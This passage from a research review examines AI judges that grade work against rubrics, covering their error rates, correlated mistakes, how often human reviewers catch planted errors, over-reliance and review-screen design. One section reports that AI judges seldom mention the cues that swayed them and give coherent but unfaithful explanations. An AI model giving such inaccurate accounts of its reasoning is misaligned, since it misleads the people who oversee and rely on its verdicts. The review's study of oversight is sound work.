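Pan and colleagues report far lower scores, mainly because they chose difficult cases. Four models first graded each response against all its criteria at once, and the researchers discarded every criterion on which the four agreed. The same models then considered each remaining criterion separately. If they now agreed, the case went into an easy set. If they still disagreed, two reasoning models reviewed the arguments, and the case entered the hard set of 1,452 only if those two agreed on the verdict. On the hard set,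 balanced accuracy was 56.0% for GPT-4o and 55.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

OpenAI's o3 scored highest on the hard set, at 84.8%, but it was also one of the two models that decided the labels. People who checked 160 labels from both sets agreed with 85% of them, so even a perfect judge would lose points because of wrong labels. The study shows that judges struggle with disputed criteria, but it can't be used to estimate how often they err on ordinary ones.

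*DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether AI agents can update software documentation, includes a smaller check. Its scoring model agreed with a human reference on 310 of 330 criteria (93.9%) across 20 tasks. One of the paper's authors had settled the disagreements in that reference after review, so the comparison wasn't blind. The agreement rate also doesn't show how many of the 20 errors were false "met" verdicts and how many were false "not met" verdicts. The agents' documentation typically scored below 50 out of 100, so a judge that marked criteria "not met" too readily could still look accurate.

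| Study | What the judge graded | Who decided the correct verdicts | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Research reports | Two human groups, then a review of disagreements | 94.7% balanced accuracy |
| Peng and colleagues | Coding sessions | The same | 89.4% balanced accuracy |
| Pan and colleagues | Disputed criteria about following instructions | Two AI models that agreed | 84.8% balanced accuracy (by a model that helped set the labels) |
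| Liu and colleagues | Software documentation | Human reference, with disagreements settled by an author | 93.9% agreement (only one judge tested) |
| *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* | Replies to health questions | Majority of two to five physicians | 79.6% accuracy |

The figure for health replies may be low because the comparison in that row covers only inexpensive judges, or because some of the criteria are hundreds of words long. Peng and colleagues, by contrast, removed criteria that were ambiguous, combined several conditions or required missing information. A team whose rubric still contains such criteria can expect more errors than those results suggest.

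### How errors add up

The agreement rate in *DOGBENCH* implies that about 6% of verdicts are wrong. If errors are independent, about 71% of reports with 20 verdicts contain at least one error (1 − 0.94²⁰).

Real errors tend to cluster, because a long or confusing piece of work can mislead the judge on several criteria. The average is still 1.2 errors per report of 20 verdicts, but fewer reports contain errors. The 20 errors in the *DOGBENCH* check, for example, could have been one in every task or ten in each of two tasks. The second case is much better for someone planning a review, provided they can tell which reports contain the errors.

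The effect on the total depends on the kind of error. If false "met" and false "not met" verdicts are equally common and independent, they partly cancel. At a 6% error rate, the total would typically be off by about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 for a 20-criterion report, and by about 0.02 for a 100-criterion report. Adding criteria makes the total more stable, although a report with no wrong verdicts becomes less likely.

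Adding more criteria doesn't average out a judge's leniency. The judge in the earlier example recognizes 97% of true passes and 60% of true failures. If the work satisfies 70% of the criteria, that judge's total will average about 0.80 instead of 0.70, whether the rubric has 20 criteria or 200.

Some scoring rules let a single verdict outweigh the rest. In *DOGBENCH*, failing any critical criterion limits the score to 60 out of 100. The limit stops many minor successes from hiding a dangerous instruction, but one false "not met" can cut a score from 95 to 60. The rubrics contain about four critical criteria per task. At a 6% error rate, again assuming independence, at least one of those four verdicts would be wrong in about 22% of cases, so critical criteria are an obvious place for extra checking.

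### Itemized against holistic accuracy

Whether to judge each criterion in a separate call is a different question from whether a total built from the verdicts is more accurate than a holistic score.

Studies seem to conflict on whether judging each criterion in a separate call improves accuracy. Pan and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, when it gave reasons, reached 82.2% balanced accuracy with one criterion per call and 70.4% with all of them together. For Qwen2.5-32B, the figures were 77.4% and 69.9%. Peng and colleagues found only small and mixed effects on research reports, but on coding sessions every model they tested lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria, often by more than 10 points. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the performance of three newer language models relative to Jev was about the same in both modes, and grading whole rubrics cost less.

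Differences in the work being graded and in the judges could explain much of this. Separate calls helped older models on disputed criteria, and they helped with very long sessions where the evidence was scattered across many steps. The collections where the mode mattered least are mainly short replies and essays. A team that grades long work should probably use separate calls, while one that grades short answers with a recent model could test whether it needs them.

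There is less evidence on whether itemized totals beat holistic scores. RULERS beat holistic scoring on essays, but the simpler checklist in the same study and the finer rubrics that DeLucia and colleagues tested brought little or no gain. Itemizing may therefore improve the grade, but not reliably enough to assume it will.

Nor does a good total show that the verdicts behind it are right. Another collection in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* contains essays by learners of English, which human raters had scored from 1 to 5 on six traits. Luna gave the same level as the human label in only 14.1% of its verdicts. Its totals nevertheless ranked the essays much as the raters' overall scores did, with a correlation of 0.66. Luna placed essays about one level too low on average, and a constant shift leaves their order unchanged. (Nearly half the human labels were averages ending in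 a half, which the researchers rounded up, so 14.1% somewhat exaggerates the disagreement.)

The opposite happened on a collection of assistant replies, where Gemini 3.8 Flash matched the human level in 54.6% of verdicts, but its totals correlated at only 0.27 with human ratings of helpfulness. A company that checks its judge only against overall human grades therefore learns little about the verdicts it shows to users.

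A judge can also be accurate but hard to audit. Jev was more accurate than two of the three language models on the health replies, and it cost about one cent for all 406 verdicts, while the language models cost between 23 cents and $1.56. But Jev gives no quote or reason, so a reviewer has to decide the criterion again to check its verdict. A slightly less accurate judge that cites evidence could lead to better final grades if reviewers use that evidence to catch and correct enough of its errors.

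### Asking several judges

If judges erred independently, a majority vote would remove most mistakes. With three judges that are each wrong on 6% of verdicts, the majority would be wrong on only about 1%.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested whether judges built in different ways make different mistakes. The researchers took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven collections graded on levels, 84 in all, and checked how Luna, Gemini and DeepSeek had graded the same cases. Of those three judges' 252 answers, 242 (96%) gave the same wrong level as Jev. If the errors were independent, about 50% would have matched, even allowing for the judges' shared tendency to grade low.

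Taking the median of the three language models' answers could have corrected Jev's wrong answer in at most five of the 84 cases. Ten of the models' answers differed from Jev's, and at least two must differ in the same case to change the median. Across the whole study, no panel that took the median verdict was reliably more accurate than the best single judge.

Not all of these are clear mistakes by the judges. Human raters disagreed among themselves on 62 of the 72 cases that several people had rated. The judges may also lack conventions that the raters had learned. On all seven collections, the AI judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. On the learner essays, where a score of 1 would mean perfect agreement, the judges averaged 0.38 with each other and 0.18 with the labels, while the human raters reached 0.50 with each other. Agreement among several AI judges may therefore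 show only that they read the rubric the same way, not that their verdicts are accurate.

Peng and colleagues got a more hopeful result when they compared the errors of three leading judges. The average overlap was 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding sessions, and they conclude that strong judges aren't interchangeable. The two results can both be right, because Peng and colleagues used clearer criteria than the scales for essays and conversations, and they counted all errors instead of the most confident ones. But the overlap isn't negligible. If it means shared errors as a fraction of all errors made by either judge, independent judges of similar accuracy would overlap by only about 4% on research reports and 7% on coding sessions.

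Extra judges are more useful for finding doubtful verdicts than for settling them by majority vote. Pan and colleagues had people label 506 difficult criteria and compared the labels with the verdicts of four models. When all four models agreed, they were right 96.6% of the time. When they split, the majority was right only 69.5% of the time, while the best single model was right 79.9% of the time. A split vote is a good reason to have a person check the verdict. A unanimous verdict is more trustworthy, but it can still be wrong if all the judges make the same error.

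Running the same judge again helps less. Peng and colleagues found that most of the gain came within three to five votes. Repeating the run removes random variation, but a judge that misreads a criterion will usually misread it every time.

### Where each error can be seen

All these error rates count only verdicts on criteria in the rubric, so they leave out any fault that no criterion covers. Liu and colleagues measured this gap in *DOGBENCH* by comparing the rubrics with criteria that the software's maintainers had written independently. On 21 tasks, the rubrics covered an average of 89% of the maintainers' criteria, weighted by importance.

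Human labelers can help find such gaps if they note any serious fault in the work before they see the rubric. An overall human grade can also help, since a low grade alongside a high rubric total suggests that the rubric has no criterion for something important.

The table sorts errors by what a reviewer has to read to notice them. The examples marked "suppose" are altered versions of the lisinopril case. The first group depends on a program being able to search the stored copy of the answer for a quote.

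| Where the error is visible | Type of error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In the record | The judge invented the quote | C2 cites a sentence about asking a pharmacist that the answer doesn't contain |
| In the record | The quote doesn't support the verdict | C5 cites words about how well lisinopril works for a criterion about the kidneys |
| In the record | The total doesn't follow from the verdicts | Suppose the record lists six "met" verdicts but reports 7 of 8 |
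| Only in the whole work | The judge overlooked a passage | C7 ignores the sentence on numbness and trouble passing urine |
| Only in the whole work | Another passage contradicts the quote | Suppose the answer advises against ibuprofen and later recommends two tablets at bedtime |
| Not visible through the rubric, because no criterion asks | The work contains a harmful statement | Suppose the answer tells the patient to stop taking lisinopril until the back heals |
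| Not visible through the rubric, because no criterion asks | The work omits something the rubric's writers forgot | The answer doesn't say what to do if the pain lasts longer than a few weeks |

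## Reviewing the verdicts by hand

A wrong verdict does no harm if a reviewer corrects it before anyone uses the grade. Two figures describe how well reviewers spot wrong verdicts. The catch rate is the share of wrong verdicts that a reviewer flags as wrong, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct verdicts that the reviewer flags as wrong. A reviewer who flagged every verdict would have a perfect catch rate, so both figures are needed to judge a reviewer.

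Nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests whether reviewers catch more wrong grades with itemized verdicts than with a single overall score. Existing studies measure what people catch in itemized AI grades, or compare ways of presenting an AI's answer on other tasks. They give an idea of how much reviewers miss and which displays make them miss more.

### What experts caught in itemized grades

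The nearest thing to a measured catch rate comes from *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), which presents an AI judge for teaching videos. The judge scores each video from 1 to 5 on criteria such as factual accuracy and topic coverage, with a rationale for every score. Twelve people with teaching experience reviewed its scores for 12 videos on 10 criteria:

1. Each expert watched the videos and scored every criterion without seeing the judge's output.
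2. The researchers planted errors by replacing some of the judge's scores, at most three per video, with scores at least two points away.
3. The experts then saw a score and a rationale for every criterion. They rated their agreement with each from 1 to 5 and could change their own score. They knew that the assistant could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors.

The researchers altered 34 scores but analyzed only 26, of which nine were too favorable to the video and 17 were too harsh. They dropped the others because the experts had no clear consensus or because spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video. An expert flagged a score by giving it an agreement rating of 1 or 2.

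| Scores shown to the experts | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| All 26 planted errors | 44% |
| Over-praise (9 errors) | 51% |
| Over-criticism (17 errors) | 40% |
| Errors of 2 points | 29% |
| Errors of 3 points | 41% |
| Errors of 4 points | 55% |
| 80 correct scores (false alarms) | 10% |

The experts missed more than half of the planted errors. Even when an error turned the lowest score into the highest, or the reverse, they missed it 45% of the time. They caught over-praise more often than over-criticism, but there were so few errors of each kind that the difference may come from the particular videos.

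Even a 10% false-alarm rate can produce more mistaken flags than correct ones, because correct verdicts usually far outnumber wrong ones. Suppose a judge gets 6% of its verdicts wrong. Among 1,000 verdicts, reviewers with these rates would flag about 26 of the 60 wrong ones and 94 of the 940 correct ones. Nearly four in five flags would be mistaken, so a flag should lead to a second look at the work before anyone changes the grade.

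The experts seldom changed their own scores, revising 21% of them where the judge's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognize a bad score without acting on it, but an expert who has already scored the criterion correctly has no reason to change anything. Of the 312 ratings where the judge's score was a planted error, the experts moved only about 11 (17% of the revisions) toward the false score and away from the reference. Scoring first probably protected them from the judge's errors. In many audits, though, the judge's verdict stands unless the reviewer overturns it, so an error that nobody flags stays in the grade.

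Seeing the judge's unaltered scores may have helped the experts. On these 86 scores, the experts' average distance from the reference fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. However, no control group rated the videos a second time without the AI, so some of the gain could come from practice. The researcher who set the reference scores had also consulted the judge's comments. With references built only from the experts' first scores, the gain shrinks to between 0.05 and 0.10 points.

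The judge sometimes supplied knowledge that the reviewers lacked. In one biology video, the narrator said that DNA replication happens in Prophase I, a stage of cell division, but it happens before division begins. In the first round, all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, while the judge flagged it.

*Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024) also found an average benefit. Experienced graders' quadratic weighted kappa rose from 0.71 to 0.77 when they saw a language model's scores and explanations, compared with 0.73 for an automated scoring system. Graders can improve on average and still accept many wrong scores from the model.

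The 44% catch rate has other limits. It is unclear whether the researchers rewrote the rationales to match the planted scores. If they didn't, a glowing rationale next to a score of 1 would have revealed the error. The experts' first scores agreed only moderately (0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect), so some "errors" may have been differences of opinion. No group saw a holistic score, so there is no catch rate for holistic scores to compare with the 44%. Detecting a 10-point difference between formats, such as 34% versus 44%, would take about 370 reviews of wrong grades in each format, and more if each reviewer contributed several.

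### A wrong total beside a correct checklist

Reviewers who see itemized information don't necessarily correct a total that contradicts it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, gave teachers identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, labeled as coming from either an AI or a person. Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, reports that more than 1,300 teachers in Greece each saw a checklist of the correct and incorrect parts of the answer and a score of 5 out of 10. The checklist justified an 8 in one version and a 2 in the other.

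The teachers then gave their own grade, and the researchers measured its distance from the correct one. When the score was too harsh, that distance was 22% larger under the AI label than under the human label. When the score was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. The teachers rated AI as less fair and less competent than a human colleague, yet they deferred to it more when it was too harsh. The effect was strongest among teachers who were younger, more educated and more confident with technology. Dolan doesn't give the distances in grade points, so the 22% could be a small difference.

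By this account every teacher saw the checklist, so the experiment can't compare itemized with holistic grades. But it suggests hiding the total until the reviewer has checked the verdicts. Computing the total by formula would prevent the specific contradiction the teachers faced, but a low total could still make a reviewer more likely to accept harsh verdicts. The experts who reviewed the teaching videos also caught over-criticism less often than over-praise. Both results are a reason to take particular care to catch false "not met" verdicts like C7.

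### Sending the doubtful cases to people

A team can also have people review only the verdicts the AI is least sure of. Google DeepMind researchers tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). The task was to decide whether 1,918 individual sentences from answers by Google's Gemini assistant were accurate. Three trained fact-checkers had labeled every sentence, and their majority decision counted as correct.

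The AI fact-checker split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotes, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and discarded badly formatted outputs. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict. The answer was right for 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual crowd workers without AI help and 80.6% for a majority vote among several workers.

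The AI was less accurate than the workers when its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or less, it was right 60.5% of the time, against 71.3% for the workers' majority vote. Using the workers' verdicts on these sentences and the AI's verdicts on the other 1,638 raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

By these figures, the AI made about 236 errors, 111 of them among the 280 low-confidence sentences. The people who reviewed that 15% of the sentences therefore saw nearly half of the errors. The other 125 or so were in sentences that the AI classified with more confidence, which nobody reviewed. The researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

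Some teams use the AI's grade to decide which answers a person reviews. *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends accepting the AI's full-credit marks and reserving human graders mainly for partly correct or ambiguous answers. That rule protects students from unfair deductions, but no person reviews a false "met" that completes a perfect score. For medical advice, where a missing warning could be dangerous, the rule would skip some of the most serious errors.

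### Showing evidence without the verdict

When a person reviews a doubtful case, seeing the AI's work on it could help or mislead them. Jain and colleagues compared ten conditions, each with its own group of about 72 crowd workers. One group worked without help, eight saw different combinations of the AI's search results, selected quotes, reasoning, verdict and confidence, and the last saw two AI outputs that argued for opposite verdicts.

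Only one display significantly improved overall accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences. It showed search results and selected quotes, with no reasoning or verdict. The table compares it with no help and with a fuller display. The workers' accuracy under the fuller display when the AI was wrong is calculated from the other figures, because the paper's text does not report it.

| What the workers saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
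|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The fuller display helped most when the AI was right, but it lowered accuracy substantially when the AI was wrong. This is over-reliance, which means accepting an AI's wrong answer when the person would have done better alone. Jain and colleagues found significant over-reliance in three conditions: the fuller display, the fuller display with confidence added, and the verdict with only confidence added. The verdict by itself also lowered accuracy when it was wrong, but the drop was just short of significant. Reasoning without a verdict did not cause significant over-reliance either. The study is therefore stronger evidence against showing the verdict with supporting material than against showing the reasoning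 alone.

Warnings did not prevent over-reliance. Every display told workers that the information could be misleading, and the tutorial asked them to be critical of it. The researchers also offered some workers a bonus, equal to their hourly rate, for at least 80% accuracy. Workers who saw the fuller display still did much worse than unaided workers when the AI was wrong. But warnings may have some effect. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, 93% of participants who had been told about AI error later reported noticing errors, compared with 81.6% of the others, although reporting that errors occurred is much easier than identifying which answers were wrong.

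The two opposing arguments caused no significant over-reliance, but they also didn't help workers when the AI was right. Overall accuracy was 64.9%, slightly below that of unaided workers. This was a weak test of debate, because nobody had trained the AI to argue both sides and the workers had to read twice as much text as in any other condition.

The benefit of quotes faded with practice. In a later round with workers from the same pool, unaided accuracy on the low-confidence sentences rose from 67.3% to 74.1%, and quotes no longer gave a significant improvement. Showing workers the complete output, including confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%. The practice effect also casts some doubt on the study's best result, an overall accuracy of 91.3% when people with quotes handled the low-confidence sentences. That result was compared with 89.3% from the first round, but the workers with quotes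 could include people from earlier rounds. In the later round, where both groups could have practiced, overall accuracy was 90.5% with quotes and 90.3% without.

### How far fact-checking resembles grading

Checking a sentence is similar to checking a criterion-level verdict. In both tasks, a person judges one statement, usually by choosing between two answers, and has some quotes to consider. People's habit of following a verdict they can see should carry over, since it doesn't depend on where the quotes come from, but other results are less likely to carry over.

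An AI that finds a good source for a fact-checker saves a web search that the person might do badly. A grader only has to search the work itself, so quotes should help most with a forty-page report and add little for the lisinopril answer, which a reviewer can read in under a minute. The quotes in the DeepMind study also came word for word from web pages, so the comparison holds only for quotes that have already been matched against the work.

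Claims of absence are harder to handle. A screen that showed only quotes, without verdicts or explanations, would be blank for C7, and the reviewer might conclude from the blank that there was nothing to find.

The AI's accuracy matters too. The fact-checker was right on only about 60% of the low-confidence sentences, so reviewers who deferred to it were often wrong. If the rates in the table held elsewhere, the fuller display would beat quotes alone once the AI was right more than about three-quarters of the time. But the AI's own verdicts would then be about as accurate as the reviewed ones, and a single reviewer would add little. The rates probably would not hold exactly, because people also do better on easier cases. The calculation still shows why hiding the AI's verdict matters most for the doubtful cases that a team sends to people.

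### When explanations help

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, got a more favorable result for explanations. They gave students ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The AI's answers came from ChatGPT-5, and the researchers chose questions so that six of the answers were right and four were wrong. They assigned 20 students to each display.

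| What the students saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and probabilities for each choice | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Recovery means rejecting the AI's wrong answer and choosing the right one. Students recovered in 38 of 80 cases when they saw AI explanations and in 22 of 80 when they saw only the answer. The gap in overall accuracy is large and statistically significant, but the evidence on recovery is weaker because the paper reports no test directly comparing these two groups. Its overall test results for recovery and accuracy are also identical to the last digit, which suggests that one set was copied by mistake.

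The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The DeepMind study compared AI help with no help, while the LSAT study compared AI answers with and without explanations. No students answered the LSAT questions unaided, so we don't know whether students given explained answers did better or worse on the four questions the AI got wrong than they would have alone. Even with explanations, students failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

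The form of the explanations may also have helped. The prompt asked the AI for a sentence or two on each of the four choices, so students who saw a wrong answer could also read about the right one. They could check each explanation against the question, which contained everything they needed. But in fact-checking, the AI gave reasons for one verdict, and checking those reasons could require finding better sources than the AI had found.

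Explanations did not help in a companion study by Cohen and colleagues, in which students chose the missing panel in a visual pattern. Students who saw an AI explanation recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5% for students who saw probabilities, though the difference fell just short of significance. In another experiment with such puzzles, 27 students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer and fell slightly to 48.8% after they saw the explanation, but only the explanation made them more confident.

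Rubric grading partly resembles both the LSAT questions and fact-checking. The reviewer can test the judge's explanation against the work on the screen, but an ordinary explanation contains only reasons for the verdict the judge gave. In a more useful explanation, the judge would state what the criterion requires and what, if anything, the closest passage lacks. A reviewer who read such an explanation for C5 would be unlikely to accept "met".

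### AI critiques as a reviewing aid

Reviewers could also use an AI critique, which points out flaws in the work or in another model's output. A well-known early example is CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained in 2024 to find mistakes in computer code. In their review of that work, Jain and colleagues report that CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but that a person working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. They also mention that a critic looking for more problems will report more that don't exist.

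The same would probably happen with critiques of verdicts. A critic that challenges every verdict on a rubric would give the reviewer a second set of claims to check, some of them false. Requiring the critic to quote the work in every objection would limit this problem. It could then challenge C7 but not C8, where it would have nothing to quote.

### How long reviewing takes

No study described here compares how long it takes to review an itemized grade with how long it takes to review a holistic one. The best available times come from the DeepMind fact-checkers. In the first round, unaided workers completed 25.2 ratings per hour, or about one every 2.4 minutes. In the ten-condition experiment, the average was 14.2 per hour, or one every 4.2 minutes. The sentences in that experiment were harder, so AI help can't account for the whole difference.

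Comparisons on the same sentences are more informative, and they show that every form of AI help slowed workers down. Workers took longest with search results that had no selected quotes, probably because these contained the most text. Displaying the AI's confidence also tended to add time. In this study, evidence made unpracticed workers more accurate, but they spent more time on each sentence.

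Reading a passage in a short answer should take far less time than searching the web, so these times are a poor guide to most rubric grading. Long work can take much longer to review, and Peng and colleagues' annotators needed about 12 minutes per question for theirs. A team can get a reliable figure by having its review software record when a reviewer opens and closes each verdict.

### Choosing what the review screen shows

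The strongest evidence on the order of information favors judging before seeing the AI's output. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article on AI health advice from Columbia University's DBMI, reports that people deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. This was true of physicians as well as laypeople, and deference was particularly strong when explanations came first. The video experts, who also judged first, made few misled revisions, which is consistent with this finding.

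Judging before seeing the AI's verdict has two drawbacks. First, people may hold on to a wrong answer. In the visual puzzle experiment, students whose first answer differed from the AI's switched to the AI's in 81.8% of cases when their confidence was lowest, but in only 35.9% when it was highest. Second, the reviewer has to decide the criterion from scratch, which takes up much of the time the AI's verdict was supposed to save. Judging first therefore suits doubtful or important verdicts better than routine ones. It can still fit into ordinary teaching. In *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026), a field experiment with 11 teaching assistants, the software showed AI drafts of feedback only after the assistants had finished grading.

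The case for showing a quote in context rests mostly on logic, since words such as "take more than the packet says" can mislead on their own. *Bridging Qualitative Rubrics and AI* (2026), a study of AI marking in engineering, reports that 13.2% of the grading errors it examined arose because students had used valid methods that the question writers had not anticipated. A reviewer who sees only the line that the AI marked wrong would have trouble recognizing such a method.

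Reviewers can still accept a bad verdict when the quote is marked within the work. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and crowd workers made decisions about tutoring with AI suggestions that were sometimes wrong. They followed wrong suggestions whether they appeared as labels, written reasoning or highlighting in the text, and did better on the same questions without one. Highlighting could also draw attention away from the rest of the work, which would be a particular problem for C7.

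Whether to show the explanation depends on whether the verdict is visible. On the LSAT questions, an answer alone was worse than an answer with an explanation. On the doubtful sentences in the DeepMind study, a verdict with reasoning and quotes misled people more than quotes alone did. One sensible compromise is to hide the verdict and explanation until the reviewer has decided, then show both if the reviewer and the judge disagree. The reviewer may then find something in the explanation that they had missed, as happened with the biology video.

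An AI judge's confidence is more useful for choosing which verdicts to review than as information for the reviewer. Showing it to reviewers contributed to over-reliance in the DeepMind study. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. They also gave AI predictions too little weight overall, so showing confidence can lead a reviewer to ignore good advice as well as follow bad advice. An earlier study of radiologists by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found no average improvement from AI predictions, and concluded that it is usually better to give a case to a person or to the AI than to a person with AI help.

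The following sequence combines these findings, though nobody has tested it as a whole:

1. The screen shows the criterion, the evidence rule and the full work. It marks the passage that the judge quoted or, for a claim that something is missing, the nearest miss. It hides the verdict, explanation, confidence and total.
2. The reviewer marks the criterion "met", "not met" or "cannot assess" and selects the passage that decided it, if there is one.
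3. If the reviewer and the judge agree, the program moves on. If they disagree, it shows the judge's verdict and explanation, and the reviewer keeps or changes the decision and gives a reason.
4. If they still disagree on an important criterion, a second person decides without knowing which verdict came from the judge. This matters because people make mistakes too. In the engineering study, 7.5% of the grading errors were human.
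5. The program stores the reviewer's first decision, the final decision and the time taken. Occasional planted errors can then show whether reviewers are still paying attention.

The marked passage should look the same in both cases, because a special color for the nearest miss would reveal that the judge had found something missing. A verdict whose quote failed the match, such as C2, would have no marked passage, so the screen should show an instruction to search the whole work. For C5, the reviewer would see "make lisinopril work less well" under a criterion about the kidneys, with no verdict or mention of "a harmful interaction" to suggest a connection. C7 would be easy to check if the judge had marked the sentence about numbness as the nearest miss. If the judge had marked the sentence about the heat pack instead, the reviewer would have to read the rest of the answer to find the error.

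## Preventing false assurance from tidy reports

Most people who rely on a grade see only the finished report, not the screen where someone reviewed it. The report gives a total, the verdicts with a quote for each, and perhaps a reviewer's name. False assurance is confidence that comes from the report's form rather than from any check. Unlike over-reliance, it can occur even when the grade is right.

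One way to detect false assurance is to corrupt a report's content while keeping its format, for instance by replacing every quote with an unrelated sentence. If readers trust the altered report as much as the original, they weren't relying on what the quotes said.

### Citations that few people check

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on chatbot answers. They asked 303 people to type ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the group. Each citation was a number that showed a web address when the reader hovered over it. Some groups got addresses from a web search on the answer, while others got random ones from earlier participants' questions.

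Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Both groups with citations differed significantly from the group without, but not from each other. After adjusting for age, politics and other traits, the researchers estimated that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and that making the citations random lowered it by 0.27.

Ding and colleagues conclude that citations raise trust even when they are random, but the evidence is thin. By subtraction, random citations added only about 0.13 points compared with no citations, and the paper doesn't report a test of that difference. The estimate relies on about 870 ratings of answers with random citations, and individual ratings typically varied by more than 2 points, so the difference could easily be chance. The analysis also appears to treat each person's ten ratings as independent, which would make all the results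 look more certain than they are. A safer reading is that readers penalized irrelevant citations only slightly, by about a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale.

One reason may be that participants rarely checked the citations. They hovered over a citation in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one, or just under 10%, and 83 of the 197 people who saw citations did so at least once. These figures overstate how much they checked, because hovering shows only a page's address, not its contents.

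People who checked a citation tended to trust the answer less. The researchers assigned citations at random but let people decide whether to check them, so the experiment can't show whether the distrust or the checking came first. Ding and colleagues favor the view that distrust leads to checking, following the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. In support of this view, people who checked a random citation didn't trust the next few answers less, as they probably would have if finding a random citation had made them more distrustful. But checking may still have lowered trust in the current answer, or an odd answer may have caused both the doubt and the check. Asking a random half of participants to check every citation would help separate these explanations.

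Either explanation is a problem for anyone who publishes grading reports. If distrust leads to checking, quotes that raise trust discourage the checks that would expose bad quotes. If checking lowers trust, readers who don't check trust the report more than they would if they had checked.

The results may not fully apply to grading. The ratings measured how much people trusted the answers, not whether they accepted wrong ones, and many of the answers were probably right. A grading record also includes the quoted words, which could make an irrelevant quote like C5's easier to notice and an invented one like C2's more convincing.

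A long column of "met" verdicts may affect readers in a similar way, by suggesting that someone considered each question separately. Ding and colleagues' comparison of one citation with five doesn't support the idea that quantity alone persuades people, but they didn't test lists of verdicts. The column can't show whether the judge was careful, because a judge that marks everything "met" produces the same column for a poor answer as a careful judge does for an excellent one.

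### Plausible reasons and precise totals

In measurement research, results have "face validity" when they look plausible. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that AI judges have high face validity because their outputs tend to be coherent even when they are wrong. They reviewed studies in which judges explained their scores and found that none had tested whether the explanations were faithful. Some had examined whether the explanations were coherent or stable, but an invented reason can be both. Later tests of faithfulness offer little reassurance. In the cue experiments, for example, judges seldom mentioned what had swayed them.

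An AI judge's scores can look plausible and still be far from those of experts, as a Polish exam shows. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three language models take the written test for membership of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on public procurement disputes. Each model wrote a judgment on the same case. The official examining committee graded the judgments out of 100, with 50 needed to pass. GPT-4o then graded them on eight criteria from the committee's documentation, with a correct legal analysis of the case for comparison.

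| Model that wrote the judgment | Committee: total | AI judge: total | Committee: legal provisions (out of 30) | AI judge: legal provisions (out of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The AI judge easily passed all three, though the committee failed them all by a wide margin. The judge's totals also varied much less, with 5 points between the best and worst, compared with 29 for the committee.

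The committee and the AI judge came closest on language, worth 10 points. The committee gave the judgments 7, 7 and 3 points for it, and the judge gave each of them 8. Their scores differed widely on substance, where the committee found provisions that didn't exist or didn't apply, and reasoning that contradicted itself. Karp and colleagues describe the judge's feedback as superficial by comparison. Good style also misled the examiners, at least briefly. They thought at first glance that the texts looked valid, and said of GPT-4.1's judgment that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully".

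This was one exam with three pieces of work. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current judge might do much better. The committee also knew that AI had written the judgments, because exam rules did not allow blind grading, though its members said this made no difference. Some bias is possible, but it could hardly explain the whole gap between 0 and 28, because at least one judgment cited articles that do not exist.

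A total such as 88 also looks exact, even though it may combine well-supported verdicts with doubtful ones. A report can print a range until someone settles the doubtful verdicts. For the lisinopril answer, four "met" verdicts had support after the quote checks, and the other four verdicts still needed a search. If the four supported verdicts are right, the true total could be from 4 ÷ 8 to 8 ÷ 8, so the report should print "0.50 to 1.00, four verdicts unresolved" instead of the judge's 0.75.

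### A signature on unread work

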